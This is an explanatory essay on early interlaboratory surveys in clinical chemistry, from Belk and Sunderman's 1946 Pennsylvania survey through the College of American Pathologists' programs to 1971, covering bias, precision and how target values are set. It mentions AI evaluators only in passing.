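# Early Clinical Chemistry Surveys, Disagreement Between Laboratories, and a First Survey of AI Evaluators

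## Hospital chemistry in the 1940s and how laboratories are compared

Clinical chemistry is the measurement of substances in blood, urine and other body fluids to help physicians diagnose and treat disease. Chemists call the substance they measure, such as glucose or calcium, the analyte. In an interlaboratory survey, many laboratories test identical specimens and an organizer compares their results. When organizers repeat the survey at intervals and grade each laboratory, it is called proficiency testing. *Making great strides in medical laboratory quality* (Noble, Martin and Ndihokubwayo, 2014) traces proficiency testing to a survey by two American pathologists, William Belk and F. William Sunderman, who in 1946 sent specimens to laboratories in Pennsylvania and neighboring states. Organizations that test AI systems also publish results that other people act on, and a similar survey could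 show how far those organizations agree.

### The laboratory before automation

Hospital chemistry developed around the treatment of diabetes. Insulin treatment began in 1922, and physicians who gave insulin needed blood glucose results quickly. Marks (1985) wrote in *Impact of new technology on the future of clinical chemistry* that every proper hospital soon set up a laboratory, though often a primitive and poorly staffed one. The range of tests stayed narrow for decades. As late as 1952, only the largest hospital laboratories offered more than 30 analyses, and most ran fewer than ten kinds on blood. Vanderlinde (2007) recalled in *A Century of Healthcare and Medical Education* that when he took over a hospital laboratory in Syracuse, New York, in 1957, glucose tests for diabetes and urea nitrogen tests for kidney disease made up 60% of its routine chemical tests.

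The equipment changed slowly too. The historian Louis Rosenfeld wrote that the clinical chemistry laboratories of 1948 differed little from those of 1925, apart from photoelectric colorimeters, which measure the strength of a color electrically. Bernstein (2014) reprints the passage in *The Evolution of Clinical Chemistry in the 20th Century*. Rosenfeld listed mostly glassware, along with centrifuges, water baths and a balance for weighing chemicals. The most complicated apparatus was a hand-operated device for measuring gases in blood.

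Most of the work consisted of making colors and judging them. To measure glucose by the method of Otto Folin and Hsien Wu, a technician first added tungstate and acid to a blood specimen, which made the proteins clump, and filtered them out. The technician heated a measured portion of the clear filtrate with an alkaline copper solution. Glucose reacts with the copper, and a molybdate reagent added afterwards turns blue, more deeply the more copper has reacted. The technician then compared this blue with the blue from a standard solution, a solution of known glucose concentration that had gone through the same steps. Many laboratories used a Duboscq colorimeter, a Parisian invention of 1854, which shows the two colors side by side. The user changes the depth of liquid that the light passes through until the colors match. At that point, leaving aside corrections for dilution,

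glucose in specimen = glucose in standard × (depth of standard ÷ depth of specimen).

A specimen twice as strong as the standard needs half the depth.

In titration, the other common technique, the technician added a reagent of known strength from a burette, a graduated glass tube with a tap, until a color change marked the end of the reaction. The volume of reagent used gave the amount of analyte. Both techniques therefore depended on correctly prepared solutions.

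Laboratories usually made their own reagents. Ready-made ones were not generally on sale before the mid-1950s, and in 1985 Marks noted that some practicing chemists still remembered making most or all of their own reagents and standard solutions. He thought this was less of a hardship than it sounds, because the reagents of the time were simple and stable. The US War Department's *Methods for Laboratory Technicians* (1941), a training manual for Army laboratories, contains many pages of recipes. Its reagent for detecting glucose in urine takes 17.3 grams of copper sulfate and 173 grams of sodium citrate, with sodium carbonate, in a liter of water. The manual recommended checking the strength of acids and bases with samples from the Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, which sold them cheaply. Each sample gave a technician an outside check on a single reagent, but not on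 the whole analysis, from the tube of blood to the figure on the report.

Laboratories could also choose among methods for the same analyte. A hospital could measure blood glucose by the Folin-Wu method, by the finger-prick version that Folin introduced in 1928, by Myers and Bailey's small-volume adaptation of an older method, or by titration. The War Department manual has four tests for albumin, a protein, in urine, and a warning that none is entirely satisfactory because other substances interfere. For most purposes, though, its compilers picked whichever of several acceptable tests best suited apprentice technicians, and they encouraged Army laboratories to standardize their technique. Even so, individual Army laboratories kept their own manuals. One of these, Sloan's *Clinical laboratory manual*, contains the procedures used at the station hospital at Camp Roberts, California, in 1941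 and 1942.

Under the Army's rules, the laboratory sent the original report to the ward and kept the duplicate. A report had to state the source of the specimen, the dates, any special circumstances and the result, but the instructions did not require a margin of error. They stated as an axiom that a neat report reflects careful technique. Neatness is weak evidence of accuracy, however, since a technician using a faulty standard solution can neatly record the wrong figure. Marks observes that clinicians of the period generally knew what their few tests were for and how to interpret them, but this knowledge did not help them judge whether a high glucose result was correct.

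### Why a laboratory cannot find its own bias by repeating a test

In this invented example, three laboratories each receive a portion of one specimen and measure its glucose five times. The specimen contains 150 milligrams of glucose per 100 milliliters, and the survey organizer uses that figure as the target value, meaning the value treated as correct.

| Laboratory | Five results (mg per 100 mL) | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Bias |
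|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 148, 150, 151, 149, 152 | 150 | 1.6 | 1.1% | 0 |
| B | 164, 165, 166, 163, 167 | 165 | 1.6 | 1.0% | +15 (+10%) |
| C | 156, 138, 150, 162, 144 | 150 | 9.5 | 6.3% | 0 |

Precision is how closely repeated results agree with one another, whether or not they are correct. The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation. Laboratory A's five results lie −2, 0, +1, −1 and +2 from their mean. The squares of those distances sum to 10. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of results, gives 2.5, and the square root of 2.5 is the standard deviation, about 1.6. The coefficient of variation, or CV, is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. It lets a chemist compare scatter between analytes that occur in very different amounts.

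Bias is a consistent difference between a laboratory's results and the target value. As a percentage it is

bias = 100 × (laboratory's mean − target value) ÷ target value.

Çevlik and Haklar (2024), in *Six SIGMA evaluation of 17 biochemistry parameters*, calculated bias this way for a hospital laboratory in Istanbul. They calculated it twice, once using the control material manufacturer's target value and once using the average of similar laboratories in outside surveys.

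Laboratory B has the lowest CV of the three, and a chemist reading its notebook would find nothing to worry about. Yet B's most accurate result is 13 milligrams too high, while C's least accurate results are off by only 12, so a physician who received a single result would have been better off with any of C's.

One way to produce B's results is a weak standard solution. Say the label reads 110 milligrams and the bottle holds 100, because someone weighed damp glucose as if it were dry or because bacteria have been feeding on it. (Folin introduced preservatives for standard solutions, benzoic acid among them.) The colorimeter equation multiplies every reading by the figure on the label, so every result comes out 10% too high, and 150 becomes 165. Repeating the test means going back to the same bottle. In general,

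result = true value + bias + chance error.

Averaging more repeats reduces the chance error in proportion to the square root of their number but does not change the bias. A hundred repeats would give laboratory B a more precise average, but it would still be about 165.

A laboratory could instead test a control specimen whose value it already knows. Laboratories now do this every day, as Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024) describe in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*. But if B's chemist makes up the control from the same jar of damp glucose as the standard, both have the same error and the check won't reveal it. *The Importance of Quality Assurance in Trace Analysis* (1988) says that a laboratory can assess its precision fairly easily without help, but that assessing its bias takes a long time and needs outside input to be objective. For example, a laboratory in Tehran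 that serves a long-running study of heart disease risk computes its CVs from its own control serum, and all are below 5%. To compare its results with target values, it relies on blinded specimens that an outside center sends every quarter, according to *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance* (2026).

Sending one specimen to several laboratories gets around the difficulty because the true value is the same for all of them. Subtracting A's mean from B's cancels the true value and leaves the difference between their biases, plus random error. With five results each and standard deviations of 1.6, random error would typically shift the gap between the two means by about 1 milligram, but the gap is 15 milligrams. Comparing the results that A and B report on their own patients would be a much less reliable way to compare their biases, since the patients themselves may differ.

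The subtraction proves that A and B disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Finding out which is wrong requires a target value, and much of the design of a survey goes into getting one.

### The steps of a survey

The organizer first prepares the specimen, usually as one large batch, then mixes it thoroughly and divides it. Each portion must have the same concentration and keep it until every laboratory has tested its share. Whole blood is difficult to keep stable because its cells continue to consume glucose after it is drawn. Freeze-dried material keeps better, but each laboratory has to dissolve it before testing. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008) note in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* that some laboratory staff dislike it because dissolving adds chances for error that a patient's specimen does not present. The same review urges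 organizers to use material that behaves as much like patients' specimens as possible.

The organizer then needs a target value. If the sample starts as a glucose-free liquid, the organizer can add a weighed amount of glucose and calculate the target. Natural material can be analyzed by a trusted reference method or by reference laboratories, which are chosen for their skill. The cheapest option is to use the average of the participants' results, but that average is unreliable when few laboratories take part. The three laboratories in the table have means of 150, 165 and 150, which average 155. Against that target, B appears only 10 milligrams high, while A and C, which have no bias, appear 5 milligrams low. Peterson and colleagues put the minimum for a stable average at about 20 laboratories.

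A larger group does not correct a shared error, however. If C had used the same faulty standard as B, two of the three laboratories would have averaged 165, and A would have been the outlier. American programs generally compare each laboratory with others that use the same instrument and method, and Peterson and colleagues list this among the limitations of proficiency testing. A laboratory may match its peers closely while the whole group sits above or below the true value. Such agreement shows that the laboratory carries out the method as others do, but only a target value obtained independently of the method can show whether the method is right.

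Distribution is mostly logistics, but participants must not know the target value. The organizer sends every laboratory the same material and a deadline, then collects the results. The organizer should also ask which method each laboratory used, since otherwise nobody can later tell whether the laboratories that reported high values had a method in common. Units and copying also need attention. If a technician writes 156 as 165, the error has nothing to do with chemistry, but in a single result it looks just like bias.

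To grade the results, the organizer compares each one with the target value and decides whether the difference is tolerable. One approach sets an allowable error in advance, which is the largest difference the survey accepts. Another divides the difference by the standard deviation of the whole group's results to get a score. The Tehran laboratory's scheme accepts results within two standard deviations of the target. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* (2021) treats a score above two as an alarm and a score above three as a real difference from the other participants. It cautions that the score depends on how widely the participants' results scatter. If the group's standard deviation is 5 milligrams, B's error of 15 milligrams scores three and stands out, but in a group so poor that its standard deviation is 15 milligrams, the same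 error scores one and passes.

A grade based on one result also mixes bias with chance. If laboratory C had sent in only its fourth figure, 162, it would have looked much like B. To tell bias from chance, organizers need repeated measurements or several specimens in each round.

Last, the organizer reports back to each laboratory, which needs to see its own result promptly, beside the target value and the other laboratories' results. Peterson and colleagues point out that a report arriving weeks after the analysis may do little to help find the cause of a failure. By then the bottle of standard solution may be empty. Even a prompt report covers only part of what can go wrong between patient and physician. The survey specimen arrives ready for analysis, so the results don't reflect errors in drawing the blood, labeling the tube or carrying it from the ward.

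## The 1946 survey by Belk and Sunderman

F. William Sunderman, a physician, directed clinical chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania's William Pepper Laboratory from 1936 to 1948. *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing*, a short history by the Wisconsin testing program WSLH Proficiency Testing, retells his account of how the survey began. In 1945 Sunderman met colleagues from other Pennsylvania laboratories to discuss shared problems, including repeated errors in test results. They agreed to send one another specimens of serum, the liquid that remains after blood clots, and to report what they found. Nobody had established the correct values beforehand, so the exchange could show only whether the laboratories agreed.

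They disagreed so much that the Pennsylvania Medical Society's Committee on Laboratories asked the group to check the more common chemical measurements in hospitals across the state. Sunderman and William Belk did so in 1946 and published "A survey of the accuracy of chemical analyses in clinical laboratories" in the *American Journal of Clinical Pathology* in November 1947. The College of American Pathologists' *First CAP Chemistry Survey* credits Sunderman with directing the work, though the article lists Belk first. The College, a professional body founded in December 1946 with Sunderman on its board, used the survey as the model for a national one.

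Later writers date the survey to 1945, 1946 or 1947, probably because of this sequence. Those who write 1947 are using the year of publication. *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* (Mahkorn, 1995), a report opposing federal regulation of laboratories, uses 1945, the year of the informal exchange, as the date of the Sunderman data that a federal official cited in a dispute before Congress in 1967.

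The survey carried no penalties. According to *Proficiency Testing 1995-2000* (Ehrmeyer and Laessig, 1995), Belk and Sunderman meant it to educate. They wanted to alert laboratory directors to a problem and expected competent directors to correct it themselves.

### Laboratories and specimens

Later descriptions give conflicting sizes for the survey. *Proficiency Testing Schemes and Traceability*, Eckfeldt's slide presentation on the College's surveys, summarizes the survey in one line and reproduces two of its charts. *Summary of Workshop 1* (Bachner, 1995) reports on a meeting of laboratory specialists that began by reviewing the 1947 article. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2022), a review of such programs, opens with a brief description of the survey.

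| Account | Laboratories | Area | Specimens | Analytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckfeldt | 59 | Pennsylvania and surrounding states | 24 samples | 7 |
| Bachner | 50, all volunteers | Pennsylvania | not given | common chemical and blood-cell tests |
| Ricós and colleagues | around 60 | United States | solutions in water | 9, all chemical |

The best-supported number of laboratories is 59. It appears to be the only unrounded figure, it fits "around 60", and Eckfeldt had the article's charts. Bachner's 50 may be a looser rounding. Noble and colleagues also include neighboring states. The medical society's request covered only Pennsylvania, so Belk and Sunderman may have added laboratories from those states later, and people who knew the survey by its origin would still have called it a Pennsylvania survey.

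The number of analytes was more likely seven than nine, though the evidence for seven is weaker than the evidence for 59 laboratories. Eckfeldt shows charts for two of his seven, glucose and hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Hemoglobin fits Bachner's mention of blood-cell tests, but it is hard to reconcile with a list of nine chemical analytes dissolved in water, because an organizer would normally have to prepare a hemoglobin specimen from blood. The description of nine analytes in water may come from a mix-up with the College's 1949 survey, which used water solutions for four of its five analytes.

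The 24 samples were presumably different specimens, because Belk and Sunderman must have mailed at least 59 samples in total, one to each laboratory. With seven analytes, that makes at least three specimens per analyte on average, and more if laboratories measured several analytes in the same specimen. That would have been enough to begin distinguishing bias from chance.

### Correct values

None of the three accounts in the table explains how Belk and Sunderman set their target values. If the specimens were solutions in water, they could have calculated the values from the weight of the ingredients, but they would have had to analyze serum or whole blood. The article's title describes a survey of accuracy, which implies a value independent of the participants. However, Ehrmeyer and Laessig write that directors learned from the survey when their analyses departed from the collective wisdom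 of the group, which sounds like a comparison with the other laboratories' results. In that case, a laboratory could have earned a good grade for an inaccurate result if the other laboratories had made the same error.

The Folin-Wu method for glucose tended to read high on patients' blood, because blood contains other substances that react with copper much as glucose does. If most participants used it, their average for a blood specimen would have been too high, and a laboratory with a more specific method would have looked wrong for reporting a lower value. A solution of pure glucose lacks those other substances, so Folin-Wu users could have exactly matched the concentration calculated from the weight of glucose added and still reported high results for their patients.

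### Grades

Ricós and colleagues report that, on average, about 35% of results were satisfactory, 50% were unsatisfactory, and a further 15% were gross errors, so nearly two results in three failed. Neither Eckfeldt nor Bachner gives these percentages. Ricós and colleagues wrote 75 years after the article appeared, and their description of the specimens is doubtful, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

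They are also averages, which can hide large differences between analytes. If 80% of the results for one of seven analytes were satisfactory, the other six would need to average only 27.5% for the overall figure to be 35%. Eckfeldt, Bachner, and Ricós and colleagues do not give grades for individual analytes or report the highest and lowest results.

Nor do they state the allowable error, and without it the percentages reveal little about how large the errors were. A rough calculation shows what is missing. Suppose the results for an analyte followed a bell curve, the normal distribution of statistics, centered on the target value. In such a curve, 35% of results lie within 0.45 standard deviations of the center and 15% lie more than 1.44 standard deviations away. The allowable error would then have been a little under half of the laboratories' standard deviation, and the threshold for a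 gross error about three times the allowable error. The size of the standard deviation follows from whatever limit one assumes:

| Assumed allowable error | Standard deviation between laboratories | Gross errors begin at |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of target | 11% | 16% |
| 10% of target | 22% | 32% |

Both rows would produce the same grades, although the laboratories' results in the lower row are twice as far apart. Real results would not follow the curve exactly. A shared bias would reduce the share of satisfactory results without increasing the scatter, and a few copying mistakes would add gross errors unrelated to the chemistry.

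The share of results judged acceptable depends on the limit chosen. Ricós and colleagues note that in the 1990s, European programs accepted cholesterol results within 3% to 18% of the target, depending on the organizer. If laboratories had a standard deviation of 11% and no shared bias, about one result in five would fall within the 3% limit and about nine in ten within the 18% limit.

Some evidence that the problem was severe does not depend on the grades. Bachner writes that the variation was large enough to lead to very different treatment for the same patient. Eckfeldt describes the 1940s and 1950s in laboratory testing as a period of "discovering how bad things are". The participating laboratories were also volunteers, so the average hospital laboratory may have been worse.

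### One specimen, two diagnoses

Even the milder row of the table shows what Bachner means. Among 59 results that follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest typically fall about 2.3 standard deviations from the center. With a standard deviation of 11%, they would be roughly 25% above and below the target value. The figures below are calculated from the bell-curve assumption and are not survey results.

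Suppose laboratories test a glucose specimen with a target value of 120 milligrams per 100 milliliters, and their results range from 90 to 150. Physicians at the time generally considered about 80 to 120 normal for a fasting patient. A physician who suspected diabetes would probably look for another explanation of the symptoms if the result was 90. If it was 150, the physician would suspect diabetes more strongly, order further tests and perhaps restrict the patient's diet. For a patient already taking insulin, a result of 150 could be a reason to raise the dose, while 90 would suggest leaving it unchanged. Raising it by mistake could be dangerous, because too much insulin can cause unconsciousness.

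Errors in measuring hemoglobin could affect care in the same way. A laboratory could report a specimen containing 12 grams per 100 milliliters as 9 or 15. A result of 9 would clearly indicate anemia, so the physician would look for bleeding or a lack of iron, and a surgeon might postpone an operation to give blood first. A result of 15 would give the physician no reason to investigate.

A patient who changed hospitals could have blood tested by both laboratories. Glucose would seem to have risen by 60 milligrams when nothing in the blood had changed, and a physician who had started treatment between the two tests might conclude that the treatment had failed. In 1949 Sunderman and Frederick Boerner published a compilation of normal ranges for 426 laboratory measurements, but published ranges could not solve this problem, because a range is useful only to a physician whose laboratory agrees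 with the one that established it.

### What the laboratory directors blamed

After the survey, someone, presumably Belk and Sunderman, asked laboratory directors why performance was so poor. Bachner lists their answers from most to least common: technicians who were too few and poorly trained, a lack of understanding between pathologists and staff, poor floor space, and miscellaneous reasons.

These explanations are plausible, because a hurried technician is more likely to misread a colorimeter or let a reaction run too long, and Marks describes many early hospital laboratories as poorly staffed. But the causes are ranked by how many directors mentioned them, not by how much error they produced. If every director mentioned training and only one suspected the standard solutions, training would rank first even if bad solutions had caused most of the gross errors. Directors were also unlikely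 to suspect their standard solutions, since repeating a test does not reveal a bad solution.

The directors also had an interest in the answer. Wagner, Carson and colleagues (1997), in *In Pursuit of Excellence*, a history of the College, describe the low standing of hospital pathologists at the time. Hospitals mostly kept them in the basement, and the American Medical Association recognized pathology as the practice of medicine only in 1943. Insurance plans paid the hospital for laboratory work, and pathologists were increasingly at odds with hospital administrators. The administrators controlled hiring and floor space, so a director who blamed a shortage of staff or space was blaming somebody else. The complaints could still be true, and a basement laboratory may well have been cramped. The complaint about poor understanding between pathologists and staff is less self-serving, since it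 puts part of the blame on the directors.

Belk and Sunderman could have checked the staffing explanation by comparing each laboratory's errors with the number of tests each technician performed and the training each had received. Even a clear association would not have proved that staffing caused the errors, because a hospital that hired too few technicians may also have bought poor equipment. A more direct check would have been to mail a ready-made standard solution with the specimen. If a laboratory's results had moved to the target value when it used the new standard, its own standard would have been at fault, however overworked its staff were.

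The distinction affects which remedy will help. In the invented example of three laboratories, a second technician at laboratory B would not fix the error, because they would use the same faulty bottle of standard solution. Laboratory C, whose results were scattered, might well benefit from more staff or better training. The College's first practical remedy, in 1951, was to supply standard solutions, which could help a laboratory like B but would do little for one like C.

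### Sunderman's testing service

Sunderman later worked on both training and testing. In 1947 he organized workshops at a naval medical center in Washington. Irene Roeckel, a pathologist who attended them, told CAP Today that no other hands-on laboratory teaching was available at the time. The workshops led to the Association of Clinical Scientists, and Sunderman became its first president in 1956.

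In 1949 Sunderman founded a Proficiency Testing Service, which hospitals and laboratories used every month to audit their own work and which also gave advice. ADLM's *F. William Sunderman, MD*, a profile by an association of laboratory professionals, calls it the first quality-control service offered to American laboratories. The College mailed its first national survey the same year, with Sunderman as referee. The monthly service had an advantage over a single survey because the next round could show whether a laboratory's correction had worked.

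Sunderman ran the service for 36 years, until 1985, then handed it to the American Society of Clinical Pathologists. By then it had processed nearly two million specimens, an average of about 4,600 a month.

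## The College of American Pathologists surveys from 1949 to 1971

In November 1947, the month Belk and Sunderman's article appeared, the Standards Committee of the College of American Pathologists proposed a survey of 100 to 200 laboratories across the country, with Sunderman as referee. According to Wagner and colleagues, nobody had yet tried to evaluate laboratory performance on a national scale. The committee expected the College to distribute standard solutions later and wanted to know first how accurate laboratories were. To prepare, the College engaged a biometrician (a statistician who works with biological data), and early in 1948 it asked the National Bureau of Standards for help in examining laboratory methods.

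### The 1949 survey

In 1949 the College mailed the specimens to 650 laboratories, more than three times the largest number in the proposal. About 500 returned results. Each laboratory received glucose, urea, chloride and calcium dissolved in water, and cholesterol dissolved in chloroform because it barely dissolves in water. Each analyte came at two concentrations, so a laboratory that measured everything reported ten results.

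The College's survey was easier to run than its predecessor because it tested only for chemicals that a supplier could weigh out and dissolve. Wagner and colleagues list the seven analytes of the 1946 survey as hemoglobin, glucose, urea nitrogen, chloride, calcium, total protein and albumin. The College dropped hemoglobin, total protein and albumin and added cholesterol.

The survey solutions also made the test easier than daily work. Technicians had to remove the proteins from blood before measuring glucose, and they usually had to extract cholesterol from serum with a solvent. The solutions needed neither step and contained no interfering substances, so a laboratory that prepared blood carelessly could still report good results. If laboratories disagreed about plain glucose in water, the likely causes were their standard solutions, reagents, reading of the color or arithmetic.

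The laboratories disagreed badly, but neither Wagner and colleagues nor the College of American Pathologists, in its own short account, says by how much. Both say only that the variations were so large that the College's Board of Governors did not want the results published. As in 1946, the laboratories that took part may have been better than average, because nearly a quarter of those on the mailing list sent nothing back and the College restricted its surveys to its own members until 1961.

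### Why the board withheld the results

The board discussed the results in June 1949 and decided to delay publication until the College had worked out how laboratories could improve. According to the College's account, board members also feared that people would misinterpret the variation, and that it could do great harm if someone used it against pathologists.

Pathologists had founded the College two and a half years earlier largely to defend their economic position, partly by arguing that laboratory testing is medical work and belongs under a physician. In Washington, where druggists had been testing urine, pathologists got a law changed in 1926 to make certain laboratory tests part of the practice of medicine. After the war, hospitals were moving laboratories under lay managers, and state health departments were starting to test patients' specimens themselves. Evidence that laboratories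 run by pathologists could not agree on the amount of glucose in a bottle of water would have helped their opponents in any of these disputes. A federal official did later cite Sunderman's data, in the 1967 dispute before Congress over laboratory regulation.

There is a reasonable case for a delay. In 1949 a laboratory director who learned that his calcium results were 15% too high could not buy a certified calcium standard from the College to correct them. Patients and physicians could have done little with news of such errors except distrust every laboratory, including the good ones. And since laboratories joined voluntarily, an embarrassing article might have discouraged some from joining the next survey.

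Although the results were withheld from publication, participants may still have seen their own. Wagner and colleagues write that in its earliest surveys of this kind, the College sent each laboratory its values alongside target values from several reference laboratories. If it did so in 1949, about 500 directors learned how far their laboratories' values were from the targets.

This disadvantaged the laboratories that had not taken part in 1949 and the physicians who used them. The College invited more than 9,000 laboratory directors when it opened its surveys in 1961, so the 1949 participants were a small minority of the country's laboratories. Other directors had no new reason to check their standard solutions, nor did physicians who used those laboratories have one to repeat a surprising result elsewhere before acting on it.

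The board had also set a condition for releasing the figures, but no date. The College sent out its first standard solutions in 1951, yet Wagner and colleagues record no release of the figures at that point. They write that survey data first appeared in the indexed medical literature in 1967. The correct year is probably 1965, when a pathology journal published a report on the College's hemoglobin surveys. In September 1970 Laurence Skendzel, Daniel Hanson and Harold Civin published "The 1949 College of American Pathologists Survey Revisited". Finkel and Miller (1973) cite it as their source for the 1949 CVs in *A Proficiency Test Assessment of Clinical Laboratory Capability in the United States*.

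The two-decade delay is hard to defend, though a delay of a year or two would not have been. The board could have published the spread of results for each analyte without naming any laboratory, and announced that standard solutions were coming. Belk and Sunderman had published their own poor results in 1947 with no remedy ready, and doing so helped lead to the College's survey.

### From occasional surveys to a regular program

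The second national chemistry survey took place in 1953 or 1954 (the College's history gives both years). The College enrolled 562 participants and received 473 results, a higher return rate than in 1949. Wagner and colleagues report little or no improvement in accuracy. The certified standard solutions had been available for about two years by then, but only College members could buy them, and nobody reports how many participants used them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the solutions worked.

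A third chemistry survey followed in 1960. Three surveys in eleven years were enough for the College's purpose, which was to find out where the problems lay. Laboratories that wanted regular checks could subscribe to Sunderman's monthly service. The College was even slower to survey other fields. In 1954 the board approved surveys in bacteriology, hematology and parasitology. The bacteriology survey went out in 1958, and there is no evidence that the other two ever did.

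The change came in May 1961, when the board gave the Standards Committee a new mandate to evaluate, certify and survey. Sullivan, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Seventy-five years of service*, date the opening of the surveys to all laboratories to the same year. Donald Brown, who chaired the committee, turned them into a regular program. In September 1962 the committee fixed a timetable:

- Each participant received the specimen together with the criteria for judging the results.
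- A week to ten days later the College mailed the expected values and a short reading list on methods.
- After three months it sent an analysis of all the results.
- After about a year it sent the committee's evaluation, with comments from an advisory group.

The second step was the most useful for tracing an error, because it came soonest.

Hemoglobin was one of the first analytes that the College surveyed repeatedly, in 1962, 1963 and 1964. Skendzel and Bradley Copeland, both members of the Standards Committee, reported the three surveys together in the 1965 article. Hemoglobin was a good candidate because an expert committee of the National Research Council had recommended a single method as the first choice for routine work, and the College had been certifying commercial standards for that method since the late 1950s. Glucose had neither advantage. In the federal survey that Finkel and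 Miller ran in the early 1970s, the average for every hemoglobin method was within 5% of the reference laboratories' value.

In 1963 the College also introduced a Comprehensive Survey covering several fields of laboratory work, with specimens that resembled patients' material more closely than the old solutions did. Just over 1,200 laboratories took part. The results for sodium in serum are among the few from this period that Wagner and colleagues' history reports in detail. Most laboratories measured sodium with a flame photometer. The technician sprays a diluted specimen into a flame, the sodium glows yellow, and the instrument measures the brightness. With some instruments, the technician added the same amount of lithium to every specimen as an internal standard, and the instrument compared the sodium light with the lithium light. If the flame flickers or the spray weakens, both lights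 dim together, so the comparison changes much less than the sodium light alone.

The average result was 139 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/l), and the standard deviation was about 3.

| Results | Within 3 mEq/l of 139 | Within 6 mEq/l of 139 |
|---|---|---|
| All methods | 73.1% | 91.7% |
| Flame photometer, direct | 71.2% | 90.9% |
| Flame photometer, lithium internal standard | 78.3% | 94.0% |
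| Expected from a bell curve | 68.3% | 95.4% |

A standard deviation of 3 around an average of 139 is a CV of 2.2%, well below the double-digit figures that seem likely for 1946. But the body keeps sodium within narrow limits, so a small percentage error matters more than it would for glucose. The last row, added here for comparison, shows another weakness. Most laboratories agreed closely, but about one result in twelve lay more than 6 mEq/l from the average, nearly twice the share that a bell curve predicts.

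Lithium helped, but it may not fully explain the better results, because laboratories with the better instrument may also have had better staff. If nearly all the results came from these two methods, the percentages imply that only about a quarter of laboratories used lithium. The limits center on the participants' own average, so they would not reveal a bias the laboratories shared.

The program grew quickly, and a 1965 survey of red blood cell measurements covered 1,600 hospitals. In June 1966 the College tried a cheaper survey for hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, and judged each result against a range based on reference laboratories' values. Wagner and colleagues describe the performance as very good. The College published this survey in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. By the mid-1960s the College was also airmailing urgent notices to any laboratory whose results were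 wrong enough to endanger patients. From 1967 it mailed specimens every quarter, with the same analytes at different concentrations each time. Before then, an analyte might have come up only once a year.

### Gilbert's analyses of the 1969 and 1971 surveys

By 1969 the College had more than 5,000 subscribers, enough to compare methods as well as laboratories. Roger Gilbert, a pathologist who shaped much of the program, analyzed that year's Comprehensive Chemistry Survey. Finkel and Rowen (1973) summarize his article in *Clinical Laboratory Performance Analysis Using Proficiency Test Statistics*. The College had mailed eight vials during the year, two at a time, and Gilbert examined the results for twelve analytes, including glucose, urea, calcium and chloride, which the 1949 survey had also covered. He had 140,730 results, about 28 times as many as the 1949 survey could have produced.

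Gilbert found that both the average result and the scatter varied with the method a laboratory used. Some methods gave consistently higher results than others across all the mailings. For other pairs of methods, the difference changed from specimen to specimen, and he could sometimes trace the change to another substance in the specimen. A steady difference is easier to handle, because a physician or survey organizer who knows its size can correct for it. No single correction works when the difference depends on what else is in the patient's blood.

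The scatter of results was more predictable than the averages. If a method's users disagreed widely in one mailing, they usually disagreed widely in the next. Automated methods tended to give a narrower range, although Gilbert cautioned that a survey is somewhat biased in their favor.

His report on the 1971 survey, which the College published in 1972, gave CVs that Finkel and Miller could compare with their own results. They wanted this comparison because they worried that laboratories might perform differently on their specimens than on the ordinary pooled serum the College had used. Their specimens were made from dialyzed serum, from which the manufacturer had removed many natural substances before adding known amounts of the analytes.

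To compare the two surveys, Finkel and Miller converted each College CV into a standard deviation at the average concentration of their own specimens. For example, a CV of 5% and two specimens at 80 and 200 milligrams, which average 140, give a projected standard deviation of 7. The two surveys had similar standard deviations for most analytes, so Finkel and Miller concluded that the scatter in their survey was not peculiar to dialyzed serum. They trusted the cholesterol comparison least, because the College had sent an abnormally high specimen and they had sent an abnormally low one.

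### Which early surveys were more variable

Finkel and Miller also compared their CVs with those of earlier surveys in several countries. Many organizers had published only one CV per analyte, covering all methods. To match these figures, Finkel and Miller merged their own results across laboratory types, methods and concentrations. They acknowledged that this hid information and made the comparison less reliable.

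Results varied more in four surveys than in theirs: the College's in 1949, a Canadian one in 1963, an Italian one that they date to 1968, and the first survey by the federal Center for Disease Control, also in 1968. Results in seven others varied about as much. The College's 1969 and 1971 surveys were not among the first four.

The 1949 result is consistent with the board's alarm. Laboratories disagreed more in 1949 than in the early 1970s even though their task was easier, since the 1949 specimens were simple solutions and the later ones came from serum. The federal survey of 1968 surprised Finkel and Miller. It took place in the same country only a few years before their own, which is a reason not to assume that the differences between surveys are explained by their dates. Its participants may have been different kinds of laboratories, or less used to mailed specimens, but we cannot tell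 which from the CVs alone.

### Why the surveys cannot simply be pooled

Before running their own survey, Finkel and Miller considered combining all these surveys into one large data set. They rejected the idea because the earlier studies differed in date, size, analytes and much else. A few invented figures show how such differences distort a CV even when the laboratories are equally good.

A specimen's concentration affects the CV. If a method is uncertain by 5 milligrams at any level, its CV is 10% for a specimen containing 50 milligrams and 2.5% for one containing 200. A survey that uses more concentrated specimens will therefore report lower CVs, even if the laboratories are no better.

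The mix of methods also affects the CV. If half the laboratories use a method that averages 100 and half use one that averages 110, and each group has a CV of 5%, the combined CV is about 7%. It would fall to 5% if every laboratory used the same method, even an inaccurate one.

How an organizer treats extreme results can matter more than either. If 99 results have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, adding a single result of 200 from a laboratory that made an arithmetic mistake raises the CV from 5% to 11%. An organizer who kept such results would appear to have found much worse laboratories. Skendzel's 1970 guidelines for the College's surveys called for removing widely deviant values before calculating the CV, and Finkel and Miller also left out outliers when calculating precision.

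Even within one survey, specimens can be hard to compare. Finkel and Miller tried to test whether particular methods behaved differently on dialyzed and pooled serum. To check their procedure, they first applied it to two shipments of blood-cell specimens that the manufacturer had prepared by the same process. Each method's bias should have been the same for both shipments. But with every target value they tried, the bias appeared to change for more than 35% of the methods, so they declared the test inconclusive.

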